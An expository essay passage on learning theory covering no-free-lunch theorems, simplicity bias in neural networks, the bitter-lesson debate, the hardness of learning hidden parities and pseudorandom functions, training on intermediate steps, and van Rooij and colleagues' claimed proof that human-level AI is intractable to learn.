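Wolpert's average gives every possible function the same weight. This is a strong assumption, although it may look like a neutral starting point, because it amounts to deciding each label by a separate coin toss. Goldblum and colleagues imagine a learner that has seen a million 1s in a row. If all sequences are equally likely, the learner should still give the next element an even chance of being 0, though few people would bet that way.

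The No Free Lunch theorem shows that nobody can learn from data without making assumptions. *Don't cite the No Free Lunch Theorem* (2019) criticizes the popular misreading that the theorem shows no model can be best at everything. The distinction matters for general AI because one set of assumptions might be enough for all the problems people care about, if those problems have enough in common. If every problem needed its own assumptions, it would also need its own specially designed learner.

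Goldblum and colleagues argue that real-world data sets share a tendency to be simple. They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs the data in some fixed programming language. Most possible data sets are not simple in this sense, because there are far fewer short programs than possible data sets. Of all strings of bits of a given length, fewer than one in a million can be output by a program at least 21 bits shorter than the string itself.

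Real data are very different from data drawn uniformly at random. An ordinary compression program shrank a large collection of Amazon reviews to 393 megabytes, but the same material took up 837 megabytes after random shuffling. Goldblum and colleagues calculate that the chance of such random data being as compressible as the reviews is less than one in 10^1,292,913,987. They also prove their own no-free-lunch theorem, which states that if the labels are random and the data set is large compared with the model, then almost certainly no setting of the model will fit the labels appreciably better than guessing. On this account, learning is impossible when the data cannot be compressed.

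### Do neural networks prefer simple functions?

Simple data help only a learner that favours simple answers. Goldblum and colleagues tested whether neural networks do.

In one experiment, researchers took tables of data on subjects such as airline delays and clicks on advertisements, and turned each row into a small picture with one pixel per column. They then trained a convolutional network, a type designed for photographs, where neighbouring pixels are related. The network made good predictions for new rows even though the pixels in these pictures were arranged arbitrarily.

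They explain this with a bound on how much worse a model can do on new data than on its n training examples. With probability at least 1 − δ, the difference in error is at most

√( (K ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n ),

where K is the length in bits of a compressed description of the model. With 100,000 examples and δ = 0.01, a model that compresses to 1,000 bits can lose at most about 6 percentage points, while one that needs 10,000 bits may lose 19. The trained networks compressed well enough for the bound to account for most of their success. This does not contradict the no-free-lunch theorems. The bound holds for random labels too, but there no short model would fit the training data in the first place.

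The second experiment used GPT-3, a language model from 2020. The researchers generated number sequences from formulas of different lengths, such as (2 + i) × i, which gives 0, 3, 8, 15 and so on. The probability that GPT-3 assigned to a sequence fell exponentially as the shortest formula for it grew longer. The largest version of GPT-3 favoured simple sequences more strongly than the smallest version did.

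GPT-3 could have picked up this preference from human writing, but GPT-2, an earlier model, showed it even with random weights and no training. It produced repetitive sequences such as 0, 0, 0... or 0, 1, 0, 1... far more often than irregular ones, and training made the preference stronger. The untrained model's results are better evidence than GPT-3's that the design of the network contributes a bias of its own, though repetition in strings of ten symbols is a very modest kind of simplicity.

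Goldblum and colleagues also doubt that a human expert has to choose the right learner for each problem. Suppose a program tries 100 million different models and keeps the one that does best on 20,000 held-back examples. With 99 per cent probability, that model's error on new data will be within 3.4 percentage points of its error on the held-back examples. Cross-validation on this scale would take an impractical amount of computation, but surprisingly little data. The guarantee assumes that new cases come from the same source as the old ones, an assumption Hume questioned.

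### What simplicity leaves unexplained

Sterkenburg and colleagues accept that neural networks seem biased towards simple functions, but deny that this explains why the networks predict well. Large networks can fit even random labels perfectly, so their capacity is too great for the classical guarantee to be useful. They also often fit noisy data perfectly. If the labels are so noisy that even the best possible model gets 10 per cent of new cases wrong, a network with no training errors must still get at least 10 per cent of new cases wrong, and more examples cannot close that gap. Yet such networks often predict well, contrary to the old rule of thumb that a perfect fit is a bad sign.

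The usual explanation is that among the many functions that fit the data perfectly, training produces a simple one. Sterkenburg and colleagues object that this explanation is about simple individual functions, while the classical theorems are about simple search spaces. They know of no theorem that links the simplicity of a single function to good predictions. Bounds such as the one above come closest, but they give a useful figure only if a compressible model fits the data, which is itself an assumption about the problem.

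Simplicity also depends on the language that describes the function. In English, "the first bit is 1" is simpler than "the first bit is 1 and the second is 0". In a language with a single word for the longer condition and none for the shorter one, the order could reverse, and the three-bit learner would predict 0 where it had predicted 1. *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) argues that keeping a network's weights small, a common training practice, already gives a strong preference for functions with short programs. But it grants that, for any finite set of data, one could choose a programming language to match any idea of simplicity. *Solomonoff induction* (2026), which examines a proposed universal method of prediction, points out that every predictor favours simplicity in some language, so finding such a bias in neural networks "can only be a starting point" for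 explaining their success.

Sterkenburg and colleagues consider three ways to complete the explanation of machine learning's success. The world may be simple, although it would be circular to infer this from the success of machine learning and then use it to explain that success. People may create some of the simplicity themselves when they collect, sort and label data. Or the useful assumptions may differ from field to field. They cite Batterman and Woodward (2025), who trace the success of neural networks on photographs to specific statistical regularities in natural images, and Teney and others (2025), who found that a standard type of network is close to ideal for images but less suitable for tables of data.

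That last finding limits what one can infer from the airline experiment. A convolutional network's preference for simple functions let it beat guessing by a wide margin on tabular data, but this doesn't make it the best preference for such data. Still, both results contradict the idea that the no-free-lunch theorems force engineers to start over with each problem.

None of this solves Hume's problem of induction. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) notes that researchers commonly defend a bias by pointing to its earlier successes. It argues that a learner also needs a "meta-inductive bias", a preference about which biases to trust, and that neither experience nor evolution can supply it. Evolution can explain how animals came to have useful expectations, since animals with worse ones left fewer descendants. But those expectations suit past environments, and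 trusting them in the future requires the same inference from past to future that Hume questioned.

### Should people build the assumptions in?

A learner therefore needs some inductive bias, and researchers disagree about who or what should provide it. Sutton wanted researchers to stop building in "how we think we think". Rodney Brooks replied about a week later in *A Better Lesson*, using Sutton's own example of computer vision. A convolutional network recognises a cat wherever it appears in the picture because people designed it to treat all positions alike. Brooks argued that training would be many times more expensive if the network had to learn this from examples.

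A rough count supports him. A 3 × 3 convolutional filter has 9 weights and uses the same 9 at every position in the picture. Without any assumption about position, a layer that turns one 32 × 32 pixel picture into another needs a separate weight for each pair of input and output pixels, which is more than a million weights.

Brooks also mentioned a network that mistook a stop sign with pieces of tape on it for a 45 mph speed limit sign. People don't make this mistake, he wrote, because they know that stop signs are red and can judge an object's true colour in different light. Researchers could build that ability in, or collect and label enough pictures for a network to learn it. Brooks thought the second option built in knowledge just as much as the first, and called it "sleight of hand" to say that it did without human ingenuity. He wanted researchers to count the total cost of a solution,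 including the electricity. At the time, a self-driving car's computers needed about 2,500 watts, compared with 20 for a human brain.

Brooks's point about data has held up better than his claim that most problems needed a person to design a specific network for them. Transformers have since taken over many tasks that used to have their own networks. Goldblum and colleagues take this as support for "soft" biases, which make some answers more likely without forbidding others. They cite evidence that transformers, which have no built-in rule about position, can end up respecting symmetries of position better than networks that have one.

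### Pearl's template and Bengio's bias

In his July 2020 blog post *Radical Empiricism and Machine Learning Research*, Pearl argued against the idea that all knowledge comes from data, whether through the senses, culture or genes. He granted that this may be a fair account of evolution but called it a bad strategy for research. Evolution is slow, whereas in the early months of Covid-19 people had to act on sparse and unreliable data, so they relied on existing models of how epidemics spread. He added that knowledge has to be stored in a form that can answer the questions people will ask, including those on the higher levels of his ladder of causation, and that people want causal explanations.

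Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, replied that this fits a scientist who already has a theory, but not a baby, a chimpanzee or a robot that has to make sense of the world without one. They must discover causes themselves, presumably from observations that include the results of their own and others' interventions. He added that human theories are sometimes wrong, and that an AI meant to find new concepts would have to go beyond them.

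Pearl answered that a baby and a chimpanzee exposed to the same stimuli, including their own playful experiments, come to understand the world differently. He attributed this to the baby's "richer inborn template", which has more blanks to fill in. He argued that causal modelling offers a precise version of such a template. Bengio agreed and said he would classify the template as an inductive bias.

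Pearl and Bengio disagreed less than their labels suggest. Neither thought a learner could start with nothing or wanted people to write down every causal fact by hand. Given a template of Pearl's kind, a learner looking at the two coins that always match would know that either X affects Y or something hidden affects both. It would also know that setting X would help decide between them, but not which is true. Such a template is a fairly general inductive bias in Bengio's sense.

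A disagreement over priorities remained. In a version of the post written for a journal, Pearl (2021) asks whether causal reasoning is a special kind of inductive bias within machine learning, or whether machine learning is a supplement to causal inference. He chooses the second, and wants existing causal theory to guide the search for causes. He writes that finding a needle in a haystack is probably impossible for someone who has never seen a needle. This is a good argument for teaching researchers about causal models, but a weaker argument that people must give machines the template, because Pearl himself says that babies are born with theirs, and nobody designed it.

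### The human knowledge in the data

Language models complicate the dispute because their training data contain an enormous amount of human knowledge, even though their designers build in very little about language. In *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs*, a post for the machine-learning conference ICLR, Rogers (2026) asks whose knowledge Sutton meant. Sutton's essay is about the knowledge researchers put into their programs, so it leaves a loophole for knowledge that models learn from data.

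Rogers thinks the comparison with chess and Go misled people. A program can generate as many games as it likes, choose which positions to study, and get equally reliable information from each. But a person has to write a text, and its quality depends on why they wrote it. Rogers describes how developers now select training data to raise scores on particular benchmarks. She likens this to the old practice of writing hundreds of rules by hand, except that hundreds of examples replace each rule. She concludes that wherever human knowledge is a large part of what a system models, the system will always depend on people, and that the field should credit and reward them for their contributions.

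This is Brooks's argument about data, applied to a case where it is much stronger. Rogers says the argument also holds for text generated by a language model, because the model relies on the same human knowledge. Such text can show a system more examples of what a summary looks like, but it can't supply new facts to summarise.

Some subjects have exact rules that already determine the answers, so a program can work them out by computation. A program that knows the rules of chess can discover good moves that no person ever played, and one that can check formal proofs can discover theorems that no person has proved. But more computation can't work out facts such as last year's rainfall in Alberta from rules alone.

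### Sutton against language models

Rogers could quote Sutton in her support. In a September 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, Sutton called language models a way of using massive computation but also "a way of putting in lots of human knowledge", and wondered whether systems that learn from experience would overtake them. In *The Bitter Lesson's Bitter Lesson*, Andrew Trask objects to Sutton's position in that interview. He agrees that babies and animals do not learn by imitating text, but argues that learning everything from scratch would throw away the computation that people and evolution have already done. This objection is awkward for Sutton because his own essay is about using computation well.

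Sutton's later remarks largely answer this criticism. He does not oppose prior knowledge, and he told Sequoia Capital in 2026 that he expects people to copy trained robots instead of training each new one from scratch. He objects to systems that stop learning. After training, a language model talks to millions of people, but "the weights never change". One of the hosts replied that chatbots remember their users and learn from the current conversation. Khurram Javed, Sutton's former student and now his business partner, agreed that context changes what a model does next, but wanted lasting changes to the weights as well. He acknowledged that the coding tool Cursor updates some of its models using large batches of its users' data.

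This view rests on what they call the big world hypothesis, that the world is vastly more complex than any agent in it, if only because it contains other agents. Every agent must therefore use approximations suited to the part of the world it is in, and revise them when it moves on. Sutton calls synthetic data "a big mistake" because a small program can generate only a small world. The hosts pointed out that some companies train self-driving cars mostly in simulation. Javed replied that engineers have to keep comparing the simulation with real roads and correcting it, and that an agent should learn to build and correct its own simulations.

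In continual learning, a network that adjusts all its weights to fit one new example damages what it learned before, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Sutton says this is "totally curable". He proposes learning a separate rate of change for each weight, so that most weights hardly move, and continually adding units with random weights for training to test. This cure has not yet been demonstrated in large systems. He and Javed have founded a company, Oak Lab, to develop these ideas, and they hope to have much better continual learning within a couple of years.

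Their agent would need an inductive bias too. Slowing changes to most of the weights assumes that most of what the network has learned will stay true, and tuning an approximation to the agent's present surroundings assumes that they will not change completely in the next moment. Averaged over all the worlds Wolpert considers, an agent that kept learning would predict no better than one that had stopped. Sutton's case for learning from experience, like the case for training on text, depends on the real world being more regular than those worlds are on average.

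## Patterns that cannot be found in feasible time

Regularities in the world help a learner only if it can find them. Sometimes a short rule produces all the labels, and the examples leave no doubt about which rule it is, but every known method of finding it would take longer than the age of the universe.

### A secret subset of bits

Hidden parity is the standard problem for studying this difficulty. Someone secretly chooses some of the positions in a string of n bits. Each training example is a random string, labeled 1 if the number of ones in the secret positions is odd and 0 if it is even. The learner has to predict the labels of new strings.

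Four bits allow 16 subsets, and four examples can be enough to identify the right one.

| String | Label |
|---|---|
| 1100 | 1 |
| 1101 | 0 |
| 1110 | 1 |
| 0110 | 0 |

The strings 1100 and 1101 differ only in the fourth bit, and their labels differ, so the fourth bit is in the subset. The strings 1100 and 1110 differ only in the third bit and have the same label, so the third bit is not in the subset. In 0110 only the second and third bits are 1, and the label is 0, so the second bit is not in the subset either. The label of 1100 must then come from the first bit, so the secret subset consists of the first and fourth positions.

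Gaussian elimination, the textbook method for solving simultaneous linear equations, does the same for longer strings. XORing two strings bit by bit gives a new string, and XORing their labels gives its correct label. The method keeps combining examples this way until it has, for each position, a string whose only 1 is in that position.

A string of 100 bits has 2¹⁰⁰ subsets, or about 10³⁰. A wrong subset gives the right label for a random string half the time, so each example eliminates about half of the remaining wrong subsets. After 120 examples, the chance that any wrong subset still fits is less than one in a million. The number of steps in Gaussian elimination grows with the cube of the string's length, as Kim and Suzuki (2024) note in *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought*. For 100 bits that is about a million steps, which take a laptop well under a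 second.

### Why gradient descent fails

Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017), in *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, tried to train a neural network on hidden parity. The network had one hidden layer with ten units per input bit, which they proved is enough to represent every parity. So weights that solve the problem existed, whereas no weights let a single threshold unit compute XOR. The network still learned more slowly as the strings got longer, and at about 30 bits it did no better than guessing after any reasonable amount of training. Thirty bits have only about a billion subsets, which an ordinary program could try one by one.

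The parities of two different subsets agree on exactly half of all strings, even if the subsets differ in only one position. A learner that has found 49 of 50 secret positions therefore predicts no better than one that has found none.

This leaves almost no information in the gradient. Write each label h(x) as +1 or −1, let p(x) be the network's output, and measure the error by ½(p(x) − h(x))². For any one weight, let g(x) be the rate at which the output changes with that weight. The gradient for the weight is then

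E[p(x)g(x)] − E[h(x)g(x)],

where E stands for the average over all strings. Only the second term depends on the secret subset, and it measures the correlation between h and g. All 2ⁿ parities are uncorrelated with one another, so the squares of their correlations with g add up to just E[g(x)²]. For a randomly chosen subset, the expected square of the informative term is therefore E[g(x)²]/2ⁿ.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove this for all the weights together and for several measures of error. If the average squared sensitivity of the output to the weights is at most G², the variance of the gradient across the possible subsets is at most G²/2ⁿ. With n = 100 bits and G = 1, the part of the gradient that depends on the subset is typically about 2⁻⁵⁰, or 10⁻¹⁵. An average over N random examples has a sampling error of about 1/√N, so detecting a signal that small would take roughly 2¹⁰⁰ examples.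 A deeper or wider network doesn't help, because the bound holds for every architecture.

The same limit applies to other methods that rely on averages. In the 1990s Michael Kearns studied statistical-query learners, which have no access to individual examples. Each query returns an average over the data, such as how often the label is 1 when the third bit is 1, and the answer may contain a small error. Kearns proved that no such learner can find a hidden parity with a polynomial number of queries unless the answers are extremely precise. A gradient is also an average over examples. Gaussian elimination avoids the limit because it compares individual examples.

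Small secret subsets are easier to find. *Learn Your Own Thoughts*, a September 2026 paper on training, states that gradient methods need a number of examples at least proportional to nᵏ to learn a subset of k bits in a string of n bits. Three secret bits out of 100 allow only 161,700 possible subsets, few enough for a learner to find the right one in feasible time. If the subset grows with the string, learning soon becomes infeasible.

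These bounds concern a subset chosen at random. An engineer who knows the subset can build it into the network. Shoshani and Shamir (2025), in *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks*, point out that the older bounds only show that each method fails on some subset, so they don't explain why training also tends to fail on the most obvious subset, the whole string. They prove that a common type of network with one hidden layer fails to learn the parity of any fixed subset above some minimum size if small random disturbances affect the training.

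Transformers have similar difficulty. In experiments by He and colleagues, small transformers were trained to give the parity of the whole string, with the final answer as the only target. They got 66 per cent right for strings of eight bits and 50 per cent for longer ones. Other models also answered without writing out any steps, but they were trained on the running parity as well as the final answer. They succeeded in 15 of 18 training runs. The network could therefore represent the solution, but the first models lacked the training signal to learn it.

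### One family of methods or all of them

Gradient descent can fail on hidden parity, a problem that a method designed for parity solves easily, and more computation can hardly narrow the gap between them. This is evidence against relying on a single general technique, but not against learning in general.

Even the claim about gradient descent needs qualifications. Abbe and Sandon (2020) prove in *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* that if some program can learn a task in polynomial time from random examples, then some network of polynomial size can learn it almost as accurately by stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts the weights after each example.

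Their construction makes the network behave like a computer. Its wiring carries out another learning algorithm, such as Gaussian elimination, and its weights serve as memory that each training step rewrites. The designer has to choose the starting weights for this purpose, but doesn't need to know which function the network will learn. One set of starting weights can work for all tasks that are learnable within a given polynomial time limit.

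Practitioners normally start from random weights and average the gradient over a batch of examples. Abbe and Sandon's construction fails if the batches are large, because averaging mixes together the information from individual examples. It also fails if there is too much random noise in the starting weights and updates. They concede that there may be no practical reason to use it instead of an ordinary learning algorithm. But it shows that any proof that gradient-trained networks cannot learn an efficiently learnable task must assume some restriction on how people set up and train the networks.

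They prove that full gradient descent, which averages over all possible strings, cannot train a polynomial-size network to learn hidden parity in fewer than 2ⁿᐟ¹⁰ steps if the updates contain a tiny amount of random noise. This holds only for sufficiently long strings. The formula gives 2¹⁰⁰ steps at 1,000 bits but only 1,024 at 100 bits, so the theorem can't by itself explain the failure that Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues observed at 30 bits.

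All these limits apply to fitting weights to labelled strings. A language model that has learned Gaussian elimination from textbooks can write a program for it and run it on 120 examples. The model would have to try the hypothesis that the labels are parities, but wouldn't need gradient descent to find the subset.

### Noise and secret keys

Gaussian elimination depends on the labels being right. Suppose one label in ten, at random, is wrong. The XOR of two labels is then right 82 per cent of the time, and the XOR of ten labels only 55 per cent. On long strings, elimination combines hundreds of labels, so its results are practically no better than coin tosses.

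This version of the problem is called learning parity with noise. The examples still contain enough information to identify the secret subset. With strings of 1,000 bits and 10,000 examples, the secret subset agrees with about 9,000 of the labels, and the chance that even one other subset agrees with as many as 7,500 is less than one in 10²⁴⁰. But the subset is hard to find. One could pick 1,000 examples at random, hope that all their labels are right, and run the elimination, but that would take more than 10⁴⁵ attempts on average. Faster methods exist, but the time they need still grows faster than any polynomial in the length of the strings. For strings of 100 bits, about 38,000 attempts are enough, which a laptop can manage.

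*Learning to Think from Multiple Thinkers* (2026) notes that researchers believe no efficient method of any kind exists. Nobody has proved this, but many people have looked for decades without finding one.

Cryptographers have built functions that seem even harder to learn. In the 1980s Oded Goldreich, Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali showed how to construct pseudorandom functions. Anyone with the secret key can compute such a function quickly, but without the key no efficient program can distinguish its outputs from coin tosses. This makes the function unlearnable in feasible time. If an efficient learner could study some inputs and outputs and then predict new outputs with 51 per cent accuracy, its accuracy would distinguish the function from real coin tosses, which it could predict only 50 per cent of the time. That would contradict the definition.

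A pseudorandom function with a 128-bit key is simple in Goldblum and colleagues' sense, unlike most of the functions in Wolpert's average. A few hundred examples would normally be enough to determine the key, but a learner that prefers simple functions would still have to find it among 2¹²⁸ possible keys.

In 1989, Kearns and Leslie Valiant extended this reasoning to more ordinary functions. With a public-key code such as RSA, anyone can encrypt messages and so produce unlimited pairs of coded and original messages. A learner that could generalise from those pairs could decode other people's messages. Kearns and Valiant showed that several types of function can express the decoding step, including finite-state machines, logical formulas and networks with a few layers of threshold units. No efficient learner can therefore predict every function of any one of these types even slightly better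 than chance, unless it can also break the code.

That conclusion depends on unproved assumptions. Kearns and Valiant assumed that no efficient program can invert RSA, factor large numbers of a particular form, or recognise which numbers are squares in a type of clock arithmetic. Pseudorandom functions require one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. All of these assumptions would be false if P equalled NP, the class of yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" has a proof that a program can check in polynomial time. Most experts think that P and NP differ, but even proving this would not show that secure codes exist.

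### Choosing the questions

A learner that can request labels for strings it chooses can solve hidden parity without algebra. It requests the label of each string that contains a single 1. The label is 1 if the position of that 1 is in the secret subset, so for 100-bit strings, 100 labels are enough to identify the subset.

This also works with noise, even if a repeated question always gets the same wrong answer. To test whether the fifth position is in the subset, the learner takes a random string and a copy with the fifth bit flipped, and compares their labels. If one label in ten is wrong, the comparison gives the right result 82 per cent of the time. A majority vote over 100 such pairs will be wrong less than once in 100 million tests. For strings of 1,000 bits, the learner can therefore find the whole subset with about 200,000 questions, although the best known methods could not find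 it from noisy random examples in any feasible time.

The difficulty of learning a finite-state machine also depends on what information the learner can get. Dana Angluin proved in 1987 that a learner can identify any such machine in polynomial time if it can ask whether the machine accepts strings of its choice and gets a counterexample each time it guesses the wrong machine. Kearns and Valiant showed that the same task is intractable from random examples alone, if their assumptions hold.

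Choosing which inputs to query helps a learner solve noisy parity, much as experiments help answer causal questions. Observations alone don't determine the answer to a causal question, whereas they do determine the hidden parity, so queries only make it quicker to find. Queries don't help with a pseudorandom function, because Goldreich, Goldwasser and Micali designed theirs to look random even to someone who chooses the inputs.

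### Training on intermediate steps

A teacher can also make hidden parity learnable by supplying intermediate results. In *Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks*, Wies, Levine and Shashua (2022) paired the secret bits and gave the learner the parity of each pair, then of each pair of pairs, and so on up to the final answer. With 32 secret bits, each example has 31 labels, including the final answer.

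Each of these labels depends on only two earlier values, so the learner can find those two by looking at pairs. Suppose the first step is the XOR of bits 1 and 4. If the bits and the label are written as +1 and −1, the product of bits 1 and 4 always matches the label, up to a fixed sign, while the product of any other pair of input bits matches it only half the time. A string of 100 bits has only 4,950 pairs to check.

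During training, the learner sees the correct earlier steps, a practice called teacher forcing. Afterwards it must rely on its own steps, and one mistake could spoil the rest. Wies and colleagues show that the damage is limited. For example, if each of 31 steps is wrong once in 1,000 times when the earlier steps are right, the final answer is wrong at most 31 times in 1,000.

They proved that a simple recurrent network can learn hidden parity this way in polynomial time, and then tested a standard transformer the size of BERT, a language model from 2018. The transformer easily learned parities on 32-bit strings when it was given the steps, but without them it had learned nothing after more than two million training iterations.

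Kim and Suzuki obtained a sharper result for a one-layer transformer. If the training data include the intermediate steps, the transformer can learn any hidden parity on n bits in a single update of its weights, given somewhat more than n² examples. The useful part of the gradient is then on the order of 1/n². For 100 bits, that is one in 10,000, compared with 10⁻¹⁵ when the learner sees only final answers.

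In the experiments, the strings had 64 bits, of which up to 32 were secret. A model trained only on final answers stopped improving almost immediately. Another was trained to match the correct intermediate steps but computed each step from its own earlier outputs, and it failed because its mistakes accumulated. The model with teacher forcing, which was given the correct earlier steps, succeeded. So did a model that ignored its later steps until the earlier ones had become informative.

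The design of these transformers made the task much easier to learn. A fixed component turned the average of two bits into their XOR, and attention depended only on position, so training only had to find which bits to combine. Wies and colleagues tested a standard transformer, so their result is better evidence about ordinary networks.

Other researchers have reduced how much the teacher must supply. In *Learn Your Own Thoughts*, the model forms its own intermediate tokens without labels. It learns the parity of the first few bits, then of one more bit, and so on, starting each stage from its latest token. But someone still has to provide the answers to these easier problems in the right order, and a worked solution would contain the same numbers. *Learning to Think from Multiple Thinkers* finds that the steps need not come in the same order in every example.

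A model that needs written steps during training may not need to write them afterward. *Learning through Internalization* (2026) proves that a simplified one-layer transformer can learn a hidden parity from written steps, then learn to give the answer directly as training gradually removes the steps. *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought* (2026) proves a similar result for a network whose number of layers grows with the logarithm of the number of secret bits.

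Wies and colleagues' most general theorem covers every function that a program can compute in polynomial time. Such a function can be broken down into simple logical operations, and a network can learn it efficiently if every example includes the result of each operation. Under the usual cryptographic assumptions, these functions include some that no efficient learner could learn from answers alone. But for a pseudorandom function, the steps would include calculations with the secret key, so a teacher would already have to know the key to supply them, and supplying them would reveal it.

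### What generated training data leave out

For some hard problems, producing correctly labelled examples is itself difficult. Suppose a learner must decide whether three colours are enough to colour a network's points so that no line joins two points of the same colour. This problem is NP-hard, meaning an efficient method for it would give an efficient method for every problem in NP.

A programmer can easily generate examples where the answer is "yes" by colouring the points first and then drawing lines only between points of different colours. For "no" examples, the programmer could include four points all joined to one another, since these need four colours. A learner trained on such data could score perfectly by looking for four points joined in this way. It would then fail on a ring of five points all joined to a sixth in the middle, which also needs four colours but contains no such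 group.

*It's Not What Machines Can Learn, It's What We Cannot Teach* (Yehuda, Gabel and Schuster, 2020) proves that every efficient generator has a weakness of this kind. An efficient generator is a program that uses random bits to produce problems with their correct labels in polynomial time. If the answer to one of these problems is "no", the random bits that produced it are a proof of that answer, because anyone can run the generator on them and check that it gives the same problem and label.

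If a generator could produce every instance of an NP-hard problem, every "no" would have a short proof, as every "yes" in NP does. NP would then equal coNP, the class of problems in which every "no" has such a proof. Under the theorem's assumption that the two classes differ, which most experts believe, the generator must leave out some instances, and the ones it produces form an easier problem.

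"Easier" doesn't mean easy, because some problems with short proofs for both yes and no answers, including those behind RSA, still seem intractable. The theorem also doesn't show that a learner will fail on the missing instances. Yehuda and colleagues tested this with a learner that had to decide whether one database query's results always include another's. Its accuracy fell by up to 30 per cent on more representative problems, so a test set from the same generator as the training data can make a learner look much better than it is.

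They describe the choice as a catch-22 between a small amount of data from the right problem and a large amount from an easier one. A slow but exact program can label small instances correctly, but it soon takes too long as the instances grow.

### How common are such problems?

Encrypted messages contain patterns that no known learner can find, but people designed them that way. It is less clear how often such patterns occur in tasks people would want a general AI to perform.

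The success of neural networks is evidence that many important tasks are not like hidden parity. In photographs, part of a pattern is usually informative on its own. Pointed ears are some evidence of a cat even before a learner has discovered whiskers, so gradient descent can improve the network gradually. Worst-case hardness is a poor guide to how difficult such tasks are in practice. Finding the best way to stretch one image to match another is NP-complete, so no known algorithm solves every case in feasible time, yet programs recognise distorted images very well.

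Tasks with many dependent steps look more like parity. One slip in a long calculation can change the result, and an almost correct method may earn no credit. Wies and colleagues cite an experiment by Maxwell Nye and others in which a language model added eight-digit numbers. It got about 35 per cent right when trained on answers alone, and over 99 per cent when also trained on the intermediate calculations.

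Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues combined parity with a simple visual task. Each example was a set of small pictures of a sloping line, and the label depended on whether the number of lines that sloped downwards was odd or even. A network trained only on these labels made no progress once the sets were large enough. It learned much faster when the researchers also labelled each picture separately. The visual task was easy, but the network could not learn it from the parity labels alone. Because the researchers built the parity into the task, the experiment doesn't show that natural tasks contain one.

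People don't usually learn such tasks from answers alone either. Schools teach long division step by step, and a language model can read the same explanations. Missing steps are a bigger problem in research, where nobody has written out a solution yet. A learner could still find one by trial and error if it can check partial results, just as someone can open a combination lock digit by digit if each correct digit clicks. Without the clicks, they might have to try all 10³⁰ combinations of a 30-digit lock.

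Nobody has a reliable way to tell in advance which tasks need written steps. One proposed measure is the number of parts of the input a learner must examine together before they reveal anything about the answer. For hidden parity, the learner must examine the whole secret subset. *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) notes that it is still a conjecture that, in general, functions with a high value of this measure can't be learned efficiently without written steps.

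Past successes can't settle the question, because a pattern that nobody can find looks like chance. If a disease depended on whether a person had an odd number of 30 particular gene variants, and half the population carried each variant independently of the rest, no single variant or group of 29 would be correlated with the disease. Doctors would probably conclude that it occurred at random.

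## A claimed proof that human-level AI cannot be learned

Hidden parities and secret codes are infeasible to learn from examples, but that doesn't show that human behaviour is. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) claim to have proved that human behaviour is infeasible to learn too. They write that creating systems with human-like or human-level cognition is "intrinsically computationally intractable", and conclude that any AI system built in the next few decades will be at best a "decoy", which resembles a human mind only until someone tests it carefully.

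Their paper is partly a protest against technology companies that call human-level AI inevitable, and against psychologists who treat AI systems as models of the mind. They assume that thinking is a form of computation, and that a program with human-like behaviour could therefore exist, but they claim that nobody can find such a program by learning from data.

### Dr. Ingenia's task

The proof concerns an imaginary engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who has examples of human behaviour. Each example pairs a situation s with a behaviour b that a person might display in it. Both are strings of bits, and s has at most n bits. B is the set of all possible behaviours, and B_s is the subset that people might display in s. The examples come from a probability distribution 𝒟.

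Van Rooij and colleagues give Dr. Ingenia much better conditions than any real engineer has:

- The data contain no errors or sampling bias, and Dr. Ingenia can keep drawing more.
- Dr. Ingenia can use any learning method, including methods that nobody has invented yet.
- Some program with the required behaviour exists, and the proof still works if that program runs quickly.

The program Dr. Ingenia finds must fit in K bits of memory. The programming language must be able to express at least simple neural networks, logical circuits or finite-state machines.

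The standard for success is very low. The learning method may fail most of the time, and the program A that it produces only has to choose a human behaviour slightly more often than a random choice would:

Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n).

If people might display two of eight possible behaviours, a random choice is right 25 per cent of the time, and A has to do slightly better than that. Its advantage, ε(n), must be at least 1/nᵈ for some fixed d once n is large enough. With n = 1,000 and d = 2, an advantage of one in a million would be enough. The learning method's chance of success may be just as small. Van Rooij and colleagues call this problem AI-by-Learning. They reason that if this idealised version is intractable, the real problem must be too.

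### The reduction

The "Ingenia Theorem" states that AI-by-Learning is intractable. The proof is a reduction, which shows that a fast method for one problem would also solve another problem already known to be hard.

The hard problem here is Perfect-vs-Chance. Someone supplies examples (x, y), in which x has n bits and y has one, and promises that one of two cases holds:

1. Some efficient program of at most k bits predicts y correctly every time.
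2. No program of at most k bits predicts y with a probability above 1/2 + 2^(−nᶜ), where c is a constant between 0 and 1.

In the second case, with n = 10,000 and c = 1/2, the best possible advantage over a coin toss is 2⁻¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁻³⁰. The task is to decide which case holds. This may be hard even though the cases are so different, because finding the perfect program may be infeasible even if it exists.

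The hardness of Perfect-vs-Chance comes from Hirahara's *NP-Hardness of Learning Programs and Partial MCSP* (2022). His proof uses randomised reductions, so an efficient solution would let randomised programs solve every problem in NP in polynomial time. The Ingenia Theorem depends on this being impossible, which most experts believe but nobody has proved.

The proof then goes as follows.

1. Suppose that some efficient method M solves AI-by-Learning.
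2. Take any Perfect-vs-Chance problem. Treat each x as a situation and each y as the behaviour in that situation, set K = k, and run M on the examples.
3. Run M many times, since any one run may fail. Test each resulting program on new examples and keep the best.
4. If the best program clearly beats chance, answer that the first case holds. Otherwise, answer that the second does.

Suppose that M succeeds in one run in 100 when a perfect program exists, and that the program it then produces is right 51 per cent of the time. A thousand runs will almost certainly include a success, and a million new examples are enough to tell 51 per cent from 50. In the second case, no program of the permitted size does measurably better than chance, so none will reach 51 per cent. M would therefore solve Perfect-vs-Chance efficiently. This contradicts Hirahara's result, so M can't exist.

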